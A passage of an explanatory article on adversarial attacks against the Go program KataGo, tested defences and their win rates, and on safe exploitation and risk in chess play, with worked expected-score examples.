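In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings to start a small share of its training games. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

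Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: more training on these positions, nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and KataGo against each other, and a different type of neural network. The first two stopped or nearly stopped the older attacks, but new adversaries beat all three defended programs. The table gives some results for the first two defences.

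| Defended program | New adversary's method | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training, December 2023 | repeatedly provokes a needless sacrifice of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More training, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More training, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring | 65,536 | 42% |

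The defences made some attacks harder. The adversary in the fourth row, which won 81% of its games, won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, and a human would find most of these attacks easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular versions of the ring without learning the general principle. The third defence tested whether the usual type of network caused the weakness. The attack still worked, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is learning by self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that aims for the positions it misjudges.

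The best chess engines also train largely on their own games, so their strength alone doesn't show that they lack such weaknesses. The long run of draws in correspondence chess is some reassurance, but correspondence players haven't trained programs specifically to beat one engine, as the researchers did to find KataGo's weakness.

### What risks remain in ordinary chess?

Perfect play in ordinary chess doesn't need randomness, because the game has no hidden information. A player who knew the exact value of every position could exploit opponents while keeping their own exploitability at 0. As with safe adaptation in tic-tac-toe, they would look at the moves that preserve the position's value and choose the one the opponent is most likely to answer badly. Becoming predictable would be fairly harmless, because a well-prepared opponent could hold the draw more easily but couldn't win.

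However, a player could not realistically learn the opponent's weaknesses from results alone. Müller and colleagues' guarantee weakens as the player's least likely sequence of moves becomes less probable. If the player chose between two drawing moves with equal probability on each of 40 turns, the probability of any one sequence would be about one in a trillion, and the guarantee would be meaningless until the match had lasted around 10²⁴ games. The player would have to get the predictions from another source, such as a network trained on human games.

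With exact values, safe exploitation would also allow an occasional losing move in a match. Suppose Black slips and White wins the first game of the small tree with Press and Convert, scoring half a point more than the game's value. White can then play Gamble in a second game with the same colours and still be sure of at least one point from the two games, as much as two draws would give.

Players don't know the exact values, so they can't be sure which moves are safe. Suppose White is 99% sure that a quiet move keeps the draw and 90% sure that a sharp one does. If the moves are sound, the quiet one wins 10% of games, the sharp one wins 30%, and the rest are draws. If either move is unsound, Black refutes it and wins half the time, and otherwise the game continues as if the move were sound. The expected scores are then

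- quiet move: 0.99 × 0.55 + 0.01 × 0.275 ≈ 0.55
- sharp move: 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.325 ≈ 0.62

The sharp move is better as long as White is at least 68% sure that it is sound. White may be overconfident, because a player looking for promising complications tends to pick the ones they have overrated, as the programs with opponent models did. The quiet move also carries some risk, with a 1% chance of being a losing mistake. Outside the endings that tablebases cover, White can reduce that chance by analysing further but can't eliminate it.
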